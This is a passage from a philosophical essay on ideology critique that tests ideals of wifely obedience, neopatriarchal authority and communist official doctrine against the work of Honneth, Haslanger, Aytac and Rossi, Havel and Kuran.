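It is unclear how the criterion applies to a woman today who spends fifteen years at home. She has a claim on the couple's property if they divorce, but she has no income of her own while married, her pension will be smaller, and employers will probably offer her less when she returns to work. Honneth does not say how much of the means is enough. He also allows that reforms may lag behind praise, and would condemn only praise with no prospect of being matched by material change. A defender of Victorian marriage could have said in 1850 that property rights were on their way, and they did begin to arrive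 twenty years later.

The criterion also depends on what the praise promises. If a preacher honours a wife for her good judgement, a law that denies her any say in the family's affairs prevents that promise from being fulfilled. If he honours her only for obedience, the promise could be fulfilled under the law of 1850, which gave her everything she needed to obey. Honneth can object that recognition ought to make people more autonomous, meaning better able to direct their own lives. He defends this with a theory that societies progress morally as they learn to value more human qualities. But a believer in wifely obedience would reject that theory, so comparing the promise with the means to fulfil it cannot settle the dispute alone.

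### Sour grapes

Even a wife who has the means to live differently may have stopped wanting to. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, named this problem after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. An adaptive preference is a desire that has shrunk to fit what a person can get. Elster means a process that happens without the person's awareness, unlike the deliberate efforts of a Stoic or a Buddhist to want less.

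Elster used the fox to criticize utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. They would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he no longer wants them. Similarly, if a country barred women from medicine for so long that no girl hoped to become a doctor, its government could truthfully report that the ban frustrated nobody's wishes.

Yet everyone adjusts to what is possible, and much of this is sensible. A short man who gives up his dream of professional basketball and takes up chess has not fooled himself. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and proposes judging them by whether the person endorses them on reflection. The philosopher Thomas Hill's imaginary Deferential Wife is a difficult case for this test. She wears what her husband likes, moves to a new city for his career and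 counts her own interests as less important than his. Andrea Westlund points out that she seems to endorse all of it wholeheartedly.

Other philosophers look at how the preference arose. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, thinks that adaptation undermines autonomy because it works through influences the person cannot be aware of. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that adaptive preferences lack autonomy when injustice has caused them. Enoch's account explains why the chess player's case seems different from that of a woman who lost interest in medicine because every college refused women. But a critic must already know that the refusal was unjust to apply this account, so the critic cannot argue that it was unjust on the grounds that the woman's preference is adaptive.

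The philosopher Serene Khader avoids questioning women's autonomy. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she treats oppressed people as making reasonable choices among poor options, and sees the problem as their lives going worse than they could. This is more respectful than doubting their autonomy, but it requires a standard for how well a life is going. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) argues that philosophers have focused too much on adaptation.

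What people do when their options improve is a more practical clue. If most housewives take jobs as soon as employers will hire them, the lack of jobs probably explains a good deal of their earlier contentment. If many stay at home, that is evidence of a real preference. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 56% of American women with children under 18 said they would rather stay at home than go out to work. Honneth thought that women today would seldom take lasting pride in being praised for their housewifely virtues, but he may have underestimated how many women value this work. Still, the women in the poll were comparing home with the jobs they could get. Some might have answered differently if childcare were cheap and the working day ended at three.

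### Women who defend the choice

The American activist Phyllis Schlafly began a campaign in 1972 against the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the Constitution but ultimately failed. Many of her supporters were housewives. She argued that a wife already had a good bargain, because the law obliged her husband to support her while she raised their children, and that the amendment would take this right away.

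Schlafly was arguing about means, as Honneth's criterion requires, but the right she defended was weaker than it sounded. Lydia McGuire had worked on her husband's Nebraska farm for over thirty years. He was rich but gave her hardly any money, and their house had no bathroom. In 1953 the state's Supreme Court refused to make him pay more, because the couple still lived together. The case is a good reply to Schlafly's legal argument, but it does not address her supporters' belief that bringing up children is better work than most jobs.

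Some women also accept restrictions they see clearly. The philosopher Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in seclusion and veil in public. They say this limits their education and movement and makes them depend on men, but they also value the propriety it signifies and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. Narayan objects to treating them as "compliant dupes of patriarchy".

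In a 1975 conversation with the American feminist Betty Friedan, Simone de Beauvoir said that society should not allow women to stay at home to raise children, because too many would choose it. Enoch's account gives a reason to disagree. He distinguishes living by one's own deepest values from having the final say over one's own life, and thinks both matter. Even if injustice has shaped a woman's wish to stay at home, overruling it also takes away her final say.

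Westlund suggests asking whether a woman who defers to her husband is prepared to answer for her deference when others question it. This is easier to find out than the hidden cause of a desire, but it requires someone to question her.

### Comparing experiences

In the late 1960s American feminists began meeting in small groups to compare their lives, a practice they called consciousness-raising. Haslanger (2021), in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, explains how such meetings can produce knowledge. She thinks ideology lies mostly in shared meanings and habits that people pick up by taking part in ordinary life. A woman who has learned them well may feel only a vague dislike of how others treat her. She has to talk to other women to find out whether she is at fault, has met one unpleasant man, or is experiencing something that happens to women generally.

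The naming of sexual harassment fits this account closely. Carmita Wood worked for eight years at a Cornell University physics laboratory, where an eminent professor kept touching and cornering her. She used the stairs to avoid him in the lift, and developed pains in her neck and back. After failing to get a transfer, she quit in 1974. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she did not know how to describe what had happened. She said she had left for personal reasons, and the state turned her down.

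Wood sought help from Lin Farley, who taught a course at Cornell on women and work. When Wood, Farley and the other women around them compared their experiences, they found that they all had similar stories. This made it unlikely that Wood had brought the trouble on herself and suggested that the professor was not an isolated case. Haslanger contrasts this with someone who doesn't take people in baseball caps seriously because of a private association. That is one person's quirk, and changing a social practice would not cure it.

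The women planned a public meeting and needed a name for its subject. They considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion", but settled on "sexual harassment" because it covered persistent remarks as well as assaults. Haslanger describes a similar invention by the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists who began meeting in 1974. Its members discovered that other people had thought all of them ugly because they were clever, and they called this "smart-ugly". Once an experience has a name, people can notice and count further cases.

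At the meeting, in May 1975, and afterwards, the organisers surveyed 155 women, and 70% reported harassment. Women who attend such a meeting are more likely than others to have been harassed, so this figure proved little about women in general. In 1981 a federal agency published much better evidence, a survey of a random sample of more than 20,000 government employees. In the previous two years, 42% of the women and 15% of the men had received unwanted sexual attention at work.

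People also disagreed about the cause of harassment. In 1975 a federal judge in Arizona dismissed a case, reasoning that the supervisor was merely satisfying a personal urge. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued in 1979 that harassment was a form of sex discrimination, because women mostly held junior jobs under men who could dismiss them. A federal appeals court had accepted a similar argument in 1977, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1986 that harassment could be illegal discrimination, though Wood never got her benefit.

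Haslanger thinks the result of such a process is warranted if the group examined its shared experience by sound methods. Members need a place to speak where more powerful people will not correct them. They should watch for bias among themselves, including believing some members more readily than others, and check their explanation against research from outside the group. If the explanation holds up, everyone else ought to weigh their claim, though other claims may outweigh it. Not every member of the wronged group has to agree. Unlike ideology critics who try to do without moral premises, Haslanger accepts them. She thinks people know that slavery is wrong without a theory of justice, and can extend that judgement to a familiar practice once they see that it resembles slavery.

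### When a group talks itself into error

Haslanger herself points out that parents who believe vaccines harmed their children also meet, compare experiences and find what looks like a pattern, and that neo-Nazis also offer each other a new way of seeing society. She answers that both groups' factual claims fail when tested, so nobody has to act on their demands. She distinguishes being justified from being persuasive, and does not expect the evidence to convert them.

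A harder case is the American panic over satanic abuse in the 1980s. Some therapists and support groups encouraged troubled people to recover memories of being tortured by cults as children. Many members were sincere and had suffered in other ways. In 1992 Kenneth Lanning, an FBI agent who had advised on such cases for years, reported that investigators had found almost no evidence for the stories of organised cults. The groups had made it a rule to believe women whom others would dismiss, as Wood's group did. Such trust makes it easier to speak about real abuse, but it also removes a check on error. Unlike these groups, Wood's group made claims that outsiders could confirm by questioning people who had never attended a meeting.

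Testing has limits. Before 1975 no survey asked about sexual harassment by name, so a critic relying only on existing research would have found nothing about it. And no survey can show whether it is unjust for a housewife to have no income of her own. Haslanger admits that her argument is seriously incomplete without an account of what makes such an inquiry objective. Her method is therefore most reliable where the complaint rests on facts, such as how often something happens and to whom.

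### The fourth test

A critic can ask whether an ideal that honours the people it confines also gives them the means to enjoy the praise, and whether they still endorse the ideal after comparing experiences with one another. A favourable answer to only one question is weak evidence in the ideal's favour. The Deferential Wife might endorse her life simply because she has never seriously considered another. A wife with a good income and a share in the house might still be miserable, and think that she alone is failing at something other women enjoy.

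Friedan's work is an early example of such a comparison. In 1957 she sent a questionnaire to her Smith College classmates, fifteen years after they graduated. The answers led her to write *The Feminine Mystique* (1963), about housewives who blamed themselves for their unhappiness. Her classmates were mostly white and well off, however, and many poorer women already had jobs and might have been glad to stay at home. A fair comparison would include these poorer women and Schlafly's supporters, and let each woman speak without her husband in the room.

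The test relies only on the judgment of the people who receive the praise, so it can miss objections from anyone else. A soldier may get his medals and his pension, talk things over with other veterans and still be proud of his service, while the people whose country he invaded might see it differently.

If women compared their experiences fairly, they would probably not all agree. Some would still want to stay at home, and others would feel that the praise had trapped them. The ideal might then be sound as a description of one good life, provided the law protects those who choose it, but distorted as a standard for every wife.

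## Patriarchal authority in the Middle East and North Africa: a test without moral premises

Haslanger's method starts from moral judgements that most people share, such as that slavery is wrong. A man who thinks fathers ought to rule their families can deny that patriarchy is unjust, and the argument then cannot go further. Political theorists who call themselves radical realists try to avoid this problem by asking how he and his children came to believe in a father's authority. They object to the belief if fathers instilled it.

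Magaña (2025) reports that realists in political philosophy complain that the subject has come to depend too heavily on moral philosophy. Radical realists also want to criticise existing societies, and hope to do so by pointing only to faults in how people form their beliefs. Their most detailed example is the authority of fathers and rulers in the Middle East and North Africa.

### Habermas, Geuss and Williams

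The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who led the Frankfurt School's second generation, proposed an earlier test of this kind in the 1970s. He compared the norms people live by with those they would have agreed to in a free discussion. In what he called the ideal speech situation, anyone who can speak may take part, make or question any claim, and express any need, and nobody uses force or threats to stop them. For example, if villagers believe that the landlord's family has a sacred right to the well, but would drop this belief once they could discuss it without fear of eviction, then the belief depended on the landlord's power.

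Habermas thought free discussion was more than a local ideal, because anyone who tries to convince others by argument already assumes that arguments should decide the matter. Geuss doubted this in *The Idea of a Critical Theory*, where he found it hard to believe that ninth-century French serfs were committed to a norm of universal, uncoerced agreement. He took a more modest version more seriously, in which critics and their audience happen to agree that a belief is unacceptable if people could have acquired it only under coercion.

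Both versions require the critic to guess how people would think in conditions that have never existed. Critics will be tempted to guess that free people would agree with them.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams looked at actual history instead. He held that rulers owe their subjects a justification. The Spartans offered none to the helots, the people they had enslaved, and declared war on them every year. If subjects accept the justification their rulers offer, that normally counts in the rulers' favour. But under Williams's critical theory principle, acceptance does not count if the power being justified produced it. He admitted that it is hard to say what counts as "produced", since most people learn their first beliefs from adults who have power over them. As one test, he suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it.

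Williams explained the point of the principle by appealing to a basic interest in freedom, which he described as "not being in the power of another". Prinz and Rossi, in *Political Realism as Ideology Critique*, built on the principle but objected to this explanation because power might have shaped the ideal of freedom too. They wanted a standard that concerned only the quality of people's beliefs.

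### Judges in their own case

*Ideology Critique without Morality* (Aytac and Rossi 2023) gives the fullest statement of the view. It begins with the risk that a critic's own moral premises are ideological. Geuss wrote that "ethics is usually dead politics", meaning that the winners of old conflicts leave their rules behind as common sense. The morals of protest movements can be ideological too. If well-off members run an antiracist movement, it may blame prejudice for harms that come mainly from poverty. Liberal and radical feminists each think their own side is the one that frees women, so a critic who takes her morals from "the movement" has to choose between them.

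They also argue that moral premises are either unnecessary or out of place. If most people already think exploitation is wrong, a critic of wage labour need only show them how it works, and they can draw the moral conclusion themselves. If the critic insists that they can't, she distrusts the same people whose experience she treats as a source of moral knowledge. This dilemma is weaker than it looks, because people who know all the facts may still need help seeing that a familiar practice resembles slavery in the ways that matter, which is partly a moral judgement.

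Aytac and Rossi's own argument starts from the same ordinary precaution that keeps a journal editor from asking a scholar to referee her own paper. She may be honest, and even its best critic, but people who judge their own case are less likely to reach the verdict the evidence supports. Aytac and Rossi see the same problem in a society where most people believe that "father has everyone's best interests at heart" because fathers taught them so.

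Psychologists have found that people tend to assess evidence, including expert reports, in whatever way suits their group, a habit called politically motivated reasoning. A group at the top of a hierarchy will therefore tend to believe that it deserves its position. Servants flatter themselves too, but masters can appoint the preachers, own the newspapers and punish mockery, so the masters' flattering beliefs about themselves spread to the servants and meet little challenge. The masters can then cite the servants' agreement as evidence that their rule is legitimate.

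Aytac and Rossi call this the self-justification of power. They count a belief as a product of it if hierarchical power explains why the belief is so common and the belief's survival helps preserve the order that depends on that power. Whether a belief meets these conditions is a question for social scientists, who can usually give only a probable answer.

On this view, power itself is neither good nor bad. The fault is bias, which power makes widespread and hard to correct. Aytac and Rossi claim only that rival beliefs would have a better chance of exposing the worst errors in a more equal society, not that such a society would arrive at the truth.

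Someone who discovers that a belief fails on both counts should stop relying on it. They also have some reason to withdraw support from the arrangement it justified, until somebody offers a better justification. Aytac and Rossi do not say whether the arrangement is legitimate all things considered, or what anyone should do about it.

They apply the argument to words as well as beliefs. The political theorist Carole Pateman showed in 1988 that classic accounts of the social contract treat the family as private and therefore outside politics. Male philosophers and politicians established this usage, and it kept a husband's power over his wife off the political agenda. Pateman opposed patriarchy, but a reader with no view on it can still check her evidence about who drew the line between public and private and who benefited.

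### Fathers and presidents

The historian Hisham Sharabi's *Neopatriarchy* (1988) describes Arab societies that had acquired modern states while keeping the authority of fathers and elders. In a neopatriarchal society, men have power over women and the old over the young, and people picture the ruler as a father. The sociologist Valentine Moghadam describes how such states educate girls, employ women and let them vote, but keep family laws that place women under the protection or control of male relatives.

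Obedience brings benefits. Sharabi noted that even people with little power can get a hearing from the wealthy through family connections. Yasin Durak found that Turkish employees who lacked rights and secure jobs often submitted to religious communities or relatives, who protected them in return. The sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti called this kind of arrangement a bargain with patriarchy. For example, a young bride who serves her mother-in-law can expect to command her own daughters-in-law later. She has a reason to teach them the rules whether or not she thinks the rules are right.

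Aytac and Rossi find self-justifying power in two places, one of which is the state. The political scientist Meral Ugur-Cinar analysed the speeches of the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and found that he presented himself as the father of the nation and protesters as unruly women and youngsters who had forgotten their place. Such language works on people who already accept a father's authority. But according to Moghadam and the sociologist Sylvia Walby, governments use their power to reinforce these family roles, which they can do by passing laws or by keeping feminist demands for reform off the agenda. Politicians who appeal to the authority of fathers are therefore drawing on a belief that they help to maintain.

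The other place is the family, where the parents who teach that elders deserve obedience also receive it. Sharabi argued that early upbringing explains much of people's later obedience to bosses and rulers. Aytac and Rossi add two studies. Islam and colleagues (2014) found that violence between partners passes from one generation to the next, and Platt and Polavieja (2016) examined how children take on their parents' views of what men and women should do.

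This evidence makes each step plausible but doesn't show how much each one matters. Islam and colleagues did their study in Bangladesh, outside the region, and partner violence is different from a belief in paternal authority. All parents also pass on their values, including couples who share the housework and raise children who expect to do the same. Aytac and Rossi answer that raising children requires some hierarchy, but that neopatriarchal families have more than they need. They admit that they don't know how much is necessary. They base their case on less hierarchical families that also raise children successfully.

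Better evidence would come from seeing what happens to the belief when the powerful stop supporting it. A 2018–2019 survey by the Arab Barometer, a research network, and the BBC offers a hint. Most respondents across the region, including most women, said that a husband should always have the final say in family decisions. Morocco was the only country where fewer than half agreed. Morocco had abolished a wife's legal duty to obey her husband in 2004 and made the couple jointly responsible for the household.

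Aytac and Rossi would predict this, but opinion in Morocco may have changed before the law did. Tunisia banned polygamy in 1956, and most Tunisians still gave the husband the final say. Tunisian law still calls him the head of the family, though, so the state had not withdrawn its support completely. To settle the matter, researchers would need surveys from before and after a reform, in countries that changed their laws and in similar countries that did not.

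### Does a bad origin discredit a belief?

Aytac and Rossi deny that they commit the genetic fallacy. One man may support absolute monarchy because his teachers drilled it into him, and another because he has read Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* and found its arguments convincing. They object only to how the first man acquired his belief, which doesn't rule out that monarchy is the best form of government.

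Sleat (2025), in *Against Realist Ideology Critique*, thinks that they can't stop there. His first objection is that a ruling group may benefit from a belief and still have reached it by sound reasoning. A health ministry, for example, looks good if people believe that its vaccines work, and the vaccines may well work. A critic can infer from the group's interest only that the belief deserves a closer look.

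Sleat also argues that a charge of motivated reasoning implies that the person got the answer wrong. When parents refuse to believe that their son takes drugs, others call it self-deception because the evidence shows that he does. It is much less clear what evidence Erdoğan overlooked when he called protesters unruly. To show that he reasoned badly, a critic would need an account of what counts as a mistake in a value judgement, and philosophers have never agreed on one.

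Rossi (2025), in *What Can Epistemic Normativity Tell Us About Politics?*, replies by drawing on reliabilism, the view that a belief is warranted if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a true belief but no warrant for it. Rossi thinks that beliefs a dominant group formed with its own position in mind and then shielded from criticism likewise lack warrant, even if they are true. He adds the philosopher Juan Comesaña's requirement that the believer also have good evidence. Subordinate people often lack it because those who might have supplied counterevidence were silenced.

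A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this kind of criticism can achieve. Suppose a daughter thinks, from what she has seen, that there is a 30% chance that her father manages money better than her mother. He then tells her that he does. Let *a* be the probability that he would say so if it were true, and *b* the probability that he would say so if it were false. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, she should now put the chance at

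0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*).

If he would say it in either case, *a* and *b* are both 1 and the answer is still 30%, so she has learned nothing from his saying it. If he would admit the truth half the time when his wife was the better manager, *b* is 0.5 and the answer rises to about 46%. Discovering that a belief came from a self-interested source removes the confidence that came from that source, but doesn't affect anything else she knows.

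The formula also shows that Sleat's first objection is partly right, because the father's interest in the claim does not fix the value of *b*. The daughter has to learn how he behaves when he is wrong, for instance whether he admits to bad investments.

Rossi's reply works well for claims like this one, because anyone with access to the household accounts can check them. It works less well for the claim that children *ought* to obey their father. Calling a process unreliable requires knowing how often it goes wrong, and there is no agreed list of right answers about what people ought to do. Sleat's second objection therefore still applies to the part of patriarchal belief that is purely about values. But much of patriarchal belief also involves factual claims. Defenders of paternal authority usually say that fathers are wiser, that families fall apart without them, or that women are too emotional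 to decide, and evidence bears on all of these.

The philosopher Rebecca Clark, who favours a more moderate version of the approach, raised the further worry that people often have several reasons for a belief. If one untainted reason is enough to justify keeping the belief, the critic will rarely succeed, but if one tainted reason is enough to reject it, people will have to give up many true beliefs. Rossi answers that the reasons are seldom so balanced in real cases. He thinks other reasons for accepting neopatriarchy exist but do little to explain why so many people accept it. This is a claim about particular populations, so critics should check it by asking people. A Jordanian woman who thinks her husband should have the final say may be repeating what her father taught her, or she may have thought hard about her religion.

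### Teachers, doctors and elected governments

Good authorities also teach people to respect them, so it is fair to ask which of them would pass the test. All the beliefs in this table come at least partly from people in authority.

| Belief | Who spreads it | Does it justify their power? | Can the people who learn it challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras's theorem is true | Teachers | No | Yes, by working through the proof |
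| Medicine works better than faith healing | Doctors | Partly | Yes, by comparing results |
| Citizens should obey an elected government | State schools | Yes | Yes, where opposition parties and newspapers are free |
| Wives and children should obey the father | Fathers, with the state's help | Yes | Not safely, if he punishes those who question him |

Aytac and Rossi discuss the teacher and the doctor. A teacher may have a biased view of her own importance, but this gives her no motive to be wrong about triangles, and a pupil who believes a theorem only because she says so has not understood it. Patients can't check a doctor's reasoning, but they can see whether the treatment works. In the political cases, by contrast, those in power teach people the belief that justifies their power.

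Elected governments are an awkward case for the test. A decent democracy teaches children that elections give it the right to govern, and it relies on their believing this, so both conditions seem to hold. Aytac and Rossi accept that their test may count against the beliefs that support many of the states, companies and families people ordinarily obey, and they regard this as a strength.

Sleat regards it as a sign that the test is crude. Every hierarchy has a story that justifies it, and any such story favours the people at the top. If their interest in the story is enough to discredit it, all hierarchies fail the test before anyone has looked at the evidence. He also thinks it odd for realists, who pride themselves on facing the facts of power, to hope for a politics in which power has no influence on belief. Some political orders may depend on beliefs that are imperfectly justified.

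Rossi replies that most radical realists would happily accept an argument against most hierarchies, and asks why that should make the argument implausible. He thinks the dispute is really about how far political theory may depart from the status quo. He treats a society free of distortion as a guiding ideal and does not assume that anyone could reach it.

A theory can have radical implications and still be true, but a test that gave the same verdict on Norway's parliament and on an absolute monarchy would be little help to people living under either. Aytac and Rossi say that the danger of distortion grows the more a belief depends on self-justifying power. This suggests that critics should compare how safely people can contest a belief, and treat failure as a matter of degree. A Norwegian can stand for election on a promise to abolish parliament, while in several monarchies a person who publicly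 insults the king can go to prison. Free elections do not protect a woman from her husband's power, however, and Aytac and Rossi warn that formal rights often do little to open up informal kinds of power.

### Are standards of knowledge any safer?

Fraser remarked in her critique of immanent critique that standards of good reasoning need defending just as moral standards do. If power can shape people's idea of justice, it can also shape their idea of evidence. In some of the region's religious courts, for example, two women's testimony on certain matters counts as much as one man's. This rule about whom to believe supports male authority as directly as any rule about obedience.

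Aytac and Rossi concede that politics influences everyone's standards of knowledge. They claim only that these standards are less compromised than moral ones, because rulers need their subjects to accept duties and so have more to gain from distorting morality than from distorting the rules of inference. Sleat is not convinced, because people have also denied that a president was legitimate by disputing facts, claiming that Barack Obama was born abroad or that Joe Biden stole the 2020 election.

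The rule about testimony suggests a better defence than the one Aytac and Rossi give. An investigator can test the rule by comparing what male and female witnesses say with recordings of the event. If the women are as accurate as the men, the rule fails at its own purpose, which was to find out what happened. Moral rules seldom allow such a check, so standards of knowledge are easier to correct, though their origins may be no purer.

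Social scientists also work in hierarchies, with professors and funding bodies at the top, so a critic who relies on them may be relying on self-justifying power. Marx faced the same difficulty when he called ruling ideas ideological and his own theory scientific. Rossi does not claim that social science is free of this problem. As with doctors, it is sensible to trust its findings more when outsiders can test them, and less when they concern how much the public should defer to social scientists.

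### Who chooses what to examine?

A critic has to decide whose power to investigate, and people disagree about who has it. As Sleat points out, some white men see themselves as victims of culture-war activists, who see white men as the oppressors. Aytac and Rossi allow moral commitments to prompt an inquiry, as in Pateman's case, as long as they play no part in its result. This keeps those commitments out of each finding, but they can still skew the overall picture. If critics examined only fathers and employers and never trade unions or universities, all their findings could be correct and the public would still get a lopsided idea of where self-justifying power lies.

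It would help to start, as Rossi proposes, with a widespread belief that justifies the existing order, rather than with a suspected group, and trace who made that belief widespread. This would show who has the power to shape opinion, even if the belief does little to keep anyone obedient. Rossi contrasts beliefs that powerful groups still promote with those left over from an earlier order. For example, people in many Western countries still admire the family with a male breadwinner, although few households can now live on one wage. The idea that workers are entrepreneurs of themselves, which Honneth criticised, began with a small network of economists and think tanks and spread as their influence grew.

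Rossi presents this as a research programme and says much of the work remains. A belief can also spread because it is useful or comforting, so its spread alone does not measure anyone's power.

Ulrich (2025), in *Ideology and Suffering*, doubts that critics can do without morality even if they choose their targets fairly. Drawing on Adorno, he argues that radical realists cannot explain why they care about power that justifies itself. People hold badly supported beliefs about many things, such as their local football team, without attracting this kind of criticism. The obvious explanation for the realists' concern is that domination hurts people. Ulrich also thinks that critics who avoid morality will miss how viciously many ideologies abuse moral concepts to justify senseless suffering. According to his research centre, Normative Orders (2025), his examples include fascist propaganda, neoliberal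 ideas of freedom and exploitation in the American housing market.

Human power over animals shows the same difficulty clearly. People who eat meat have an interest in believing that pigs matter little, and pigs cannot dispute it. This is a good reason to distrust the belief, but someone who then asks what to do will soon need a view about pain. Magaña, whose 2025 article is about animals and realist ideology critique, has also written on speciesism, the favourable treatment of some animals because of their species. In that work, Magaña recommends supplementing the moral approach with an epistemic one.

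Radical realists could accept most of this. Aytac and Rossi say that moral argument may accompany their kind of criticism, and Rossi describes its purpose as making politics "epistemically safer" for moral judgements. He wants people to examine where their moral convictions came from before they act on them. On that understanding, the test filters moral beliefs and does not replace them. A critic can use it to challenge a man's belief in the rule of fathers, but not to show him what kind of family to have instead.

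### The fifth test

The fifth test is whether the power that a belief justifies also sustains that belief. To apply it, a critic should find out who spreads the belief, whether they would have spread it even if it were false, and what happens to people who deny it. Where possible, she should also check whether the belief has weakened in places where the power has.

She has to check whether the power that produced a belief is the same power the belief justifies. King Mohammed VI, a hereditary monarch with great influence over what Moroccans hear, backed the country's 2004 family law. If Moroccans now believe in equality between spouses partly because he endorsed it, his power helped produce their belief. But the belief does not justify his rule, and it weakens the husbands whose authority the old law protected. A belief that the monarchy is sacred, however, would justify his rule.

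This test casts doubt on the vassal's loyalty, even though that loyalty never contradicts itself in practice. If lords demand the oath, choose the priests who preach on it and ruin anyone who breaks it, the vassal's sincere devotion is no evidence that he needs a lord. He may still need one, for instance if raiders are on the border, but he would have to judge that from what he knows about raiders, preferably in conversation with people who have nothing to fear from the lord.

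A harmful belief can pass the test because the person it served has gone. A widow may still refuse to spend money on herself, even for a winter coat, because her husband always said that women waste it. Nobody's power depends on her believing this any more.

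## Official ideals under one-party rule

The communist governments of Eastern Europe ran the schools, newspapers and publishing houses, and used them to teach that the working class was in charge. A radical realist would expect plenty of self-justifying power there. Yet by the 1970s many people in these countries no longer believed what their rulers taught, and the rulers still stayed in power until 1989.

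### Marcuse on Soviet Marxism

In *Soviet Marxism* (1958), Herbert Marcuse, a member of the Frankfurt School, judged the Soviet Union by the theory its leaders professed. Marx had expected workers to take over production and run it themselves. The Soviet state had taken over the factories but gave the workers no control of them, and Marcuse argued that nationalisation without control from below is just a technique for getting more work out of people. Soviet leaders said the country first had to catch up with the capitalist West, so people had to accept discipline now for the sake of a free society that was always postponed.

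Marcuse also thought that official Marxism had turned into a ritual. Party speakers repeated the same few formulas whatever the occasion. Citizens had to behave as if their state had already achieved freedom and justice, and reciting the formulas helped to ensure that they did. The Soviet state was justifying domination with a theory that Marx had developed to expose it.

Some communists made similar criticisms. Milovan Djilas, who was one of the most powerful men in Yugoslavia until 1954, argued in *The New Class* (1957) that party officials had become a ruling class because they controlled the nationalised property and enjoyed the benefits of owning it. He was in prison when the book came out in New York.

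Critics of Marcuse replied that nobody needs Marx's standards to condemn a labour camp, and some American reviewers found him harsher on the West than on the Soviet Union. The first point is right, but an external standard was easier for Soviet officials to dismiss as bourgeois, a charge they could not make against Marx. Marcuse thought that teaching Marxism to a whole population might still endanger the rulers, since it gave their subjects a theory of exploitation.

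### The greengrocer's window

Marcuse studied official doctrine from abroad, while the Czech playwright Václav Havel, who later became president, described how people lived with it. In *The Power of the Powerless*, Havel (1978) imagines a greengrocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" among the onions and carrots in his window. The sign came from headquarters with the vegetables, and he has never given much thought to how the workers might unite. He displays it because everyone does and because he could get into trouble if he refused.

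Havel interprets the greengrocer's sign as a message to his superiors and to possible informers: "I am obedient and therefore I have the right to be left in peace." Havel argues that the greengrocer would be ashamed to put up a sign stating plainly that he was afraid and did as he was told, even though it would be true. The actual slogan spares him this shame, but only because its ideal is decent enough that he can always ask what is wrong with the workers of the world uniting.

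Hardly anyone reads the greengrocer's sign. A woman who stops at the shop notices whether there are tomatoes, and she may have hung a similar slogan in her office corridor an hour earlier. But everyone is aware that the slogans are everywhere, so they know what the authorities expect. By displaying a slogan, the greengrocer and the office worker each make it harder for the other to refuse to display one. Havel calls them both victims and instruments of the system, and he says the same of the prime minister, who has more power but is also more deeply involved.

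If the greengrocer stops putting up the sign and starts saying what he thinks, he loses his post as manager and goes to work in the warehouse for less pay. He loses his holiday in Bulgaria, and his children may not get into university. Most of the people who punish him do it without conviction, to avoid falling under suspicion themselves. Unlike Marx's spinner, who could try another mill, the greengrocer has no employer but the state, and Havel notes that this makes such pressure easier to apply.

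Havel cites no survey to support his claim that the overwhelming majority of shopkeepers never think about their slogans. He also concedes that ideology still had a stronger hold in Russia. His most hopeful claim, that one person who lives truthfully threatens the entire system, looks exaggerated. Charter 77, the human rights declaration he helped to launch, had gathered fewer than 2,000 signatures by 1989, and the government lasted nearly thirteen years after its launch. But the essay did encourage people who were already taking risks. Zbigniew Bujak, an activist at the Ursus tractor factory near Warsaw, recalled that it arrived in 1979, when he and his friends had begun to doubt themselves and other workers thought they were crazy.

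### How support can collapse

Kuran developed a model that explains why one protester usually achieves nothing but occasionally starts a revolution. According to Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, people who decide which side to support in public weigh what others will do to them against the discomfort of lying. Let *S* be the share of people who openly support the opposition, and let *x* be one woman's private sympathy for it, from 0 to 1. She will side with the opposition in public if

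*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

*F* is the benefit of being known to support the opposition, and *f* is the benefit of being known to support the government. Each grows as that side gains supporters. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greater the closer her public position is to her real one. The formula leaves out her hopes for the country because one person's declaration hardly ever changes the outcome. Her threshold is the smallest *S* at which she would speak out.

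Suppose ten people live in an apartment block, and each will sign a petition against the government once enough neighbours have signed. The table shows how many signatures each person needs to see before signing.

| Resident | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | never |
| Autumn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | never |

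In spring A signs and nobody follows, because B and C will each sign only after two others have. An informer would report one troublemaker and nine loyal citizens. Over the summer the police mistreat B's son, and B becomes willing to sign second. This slight change in one resident is the only one. In autumn A signs, then B, which is enough for C, and so on until nine of the ten residents have signed.

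The model also explains why widespread anger may not lead to protest. If all ten residents needed to see just one signature before signing, most of them would be readier to protest than they are in the table, but nobody would sign because nobody would go first. Kuran concludes that growing discontent can prepare a revolution but cannot start one by itself.

So even well-informed people will misjudge how secure a government is. In September 1977 the CIA concluded that the Shah of Iran's position was very secure, and sixteen months later he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against him, had told close associates the previous spring that the Shah would survive.

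Kuran applied the model to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). In May 1989 East Germany announced that almost 99% of voters had backed the official list in local elections. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police did not shoot. Two weeks later about 300,000 marched, and on 9 November the Berlin Wall opened. When East Germans voted freely the following March, the renamed ruling party got 16%. In a poll around the same time, only 5% said that a year earlier they had expected such a peaceful revolution, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

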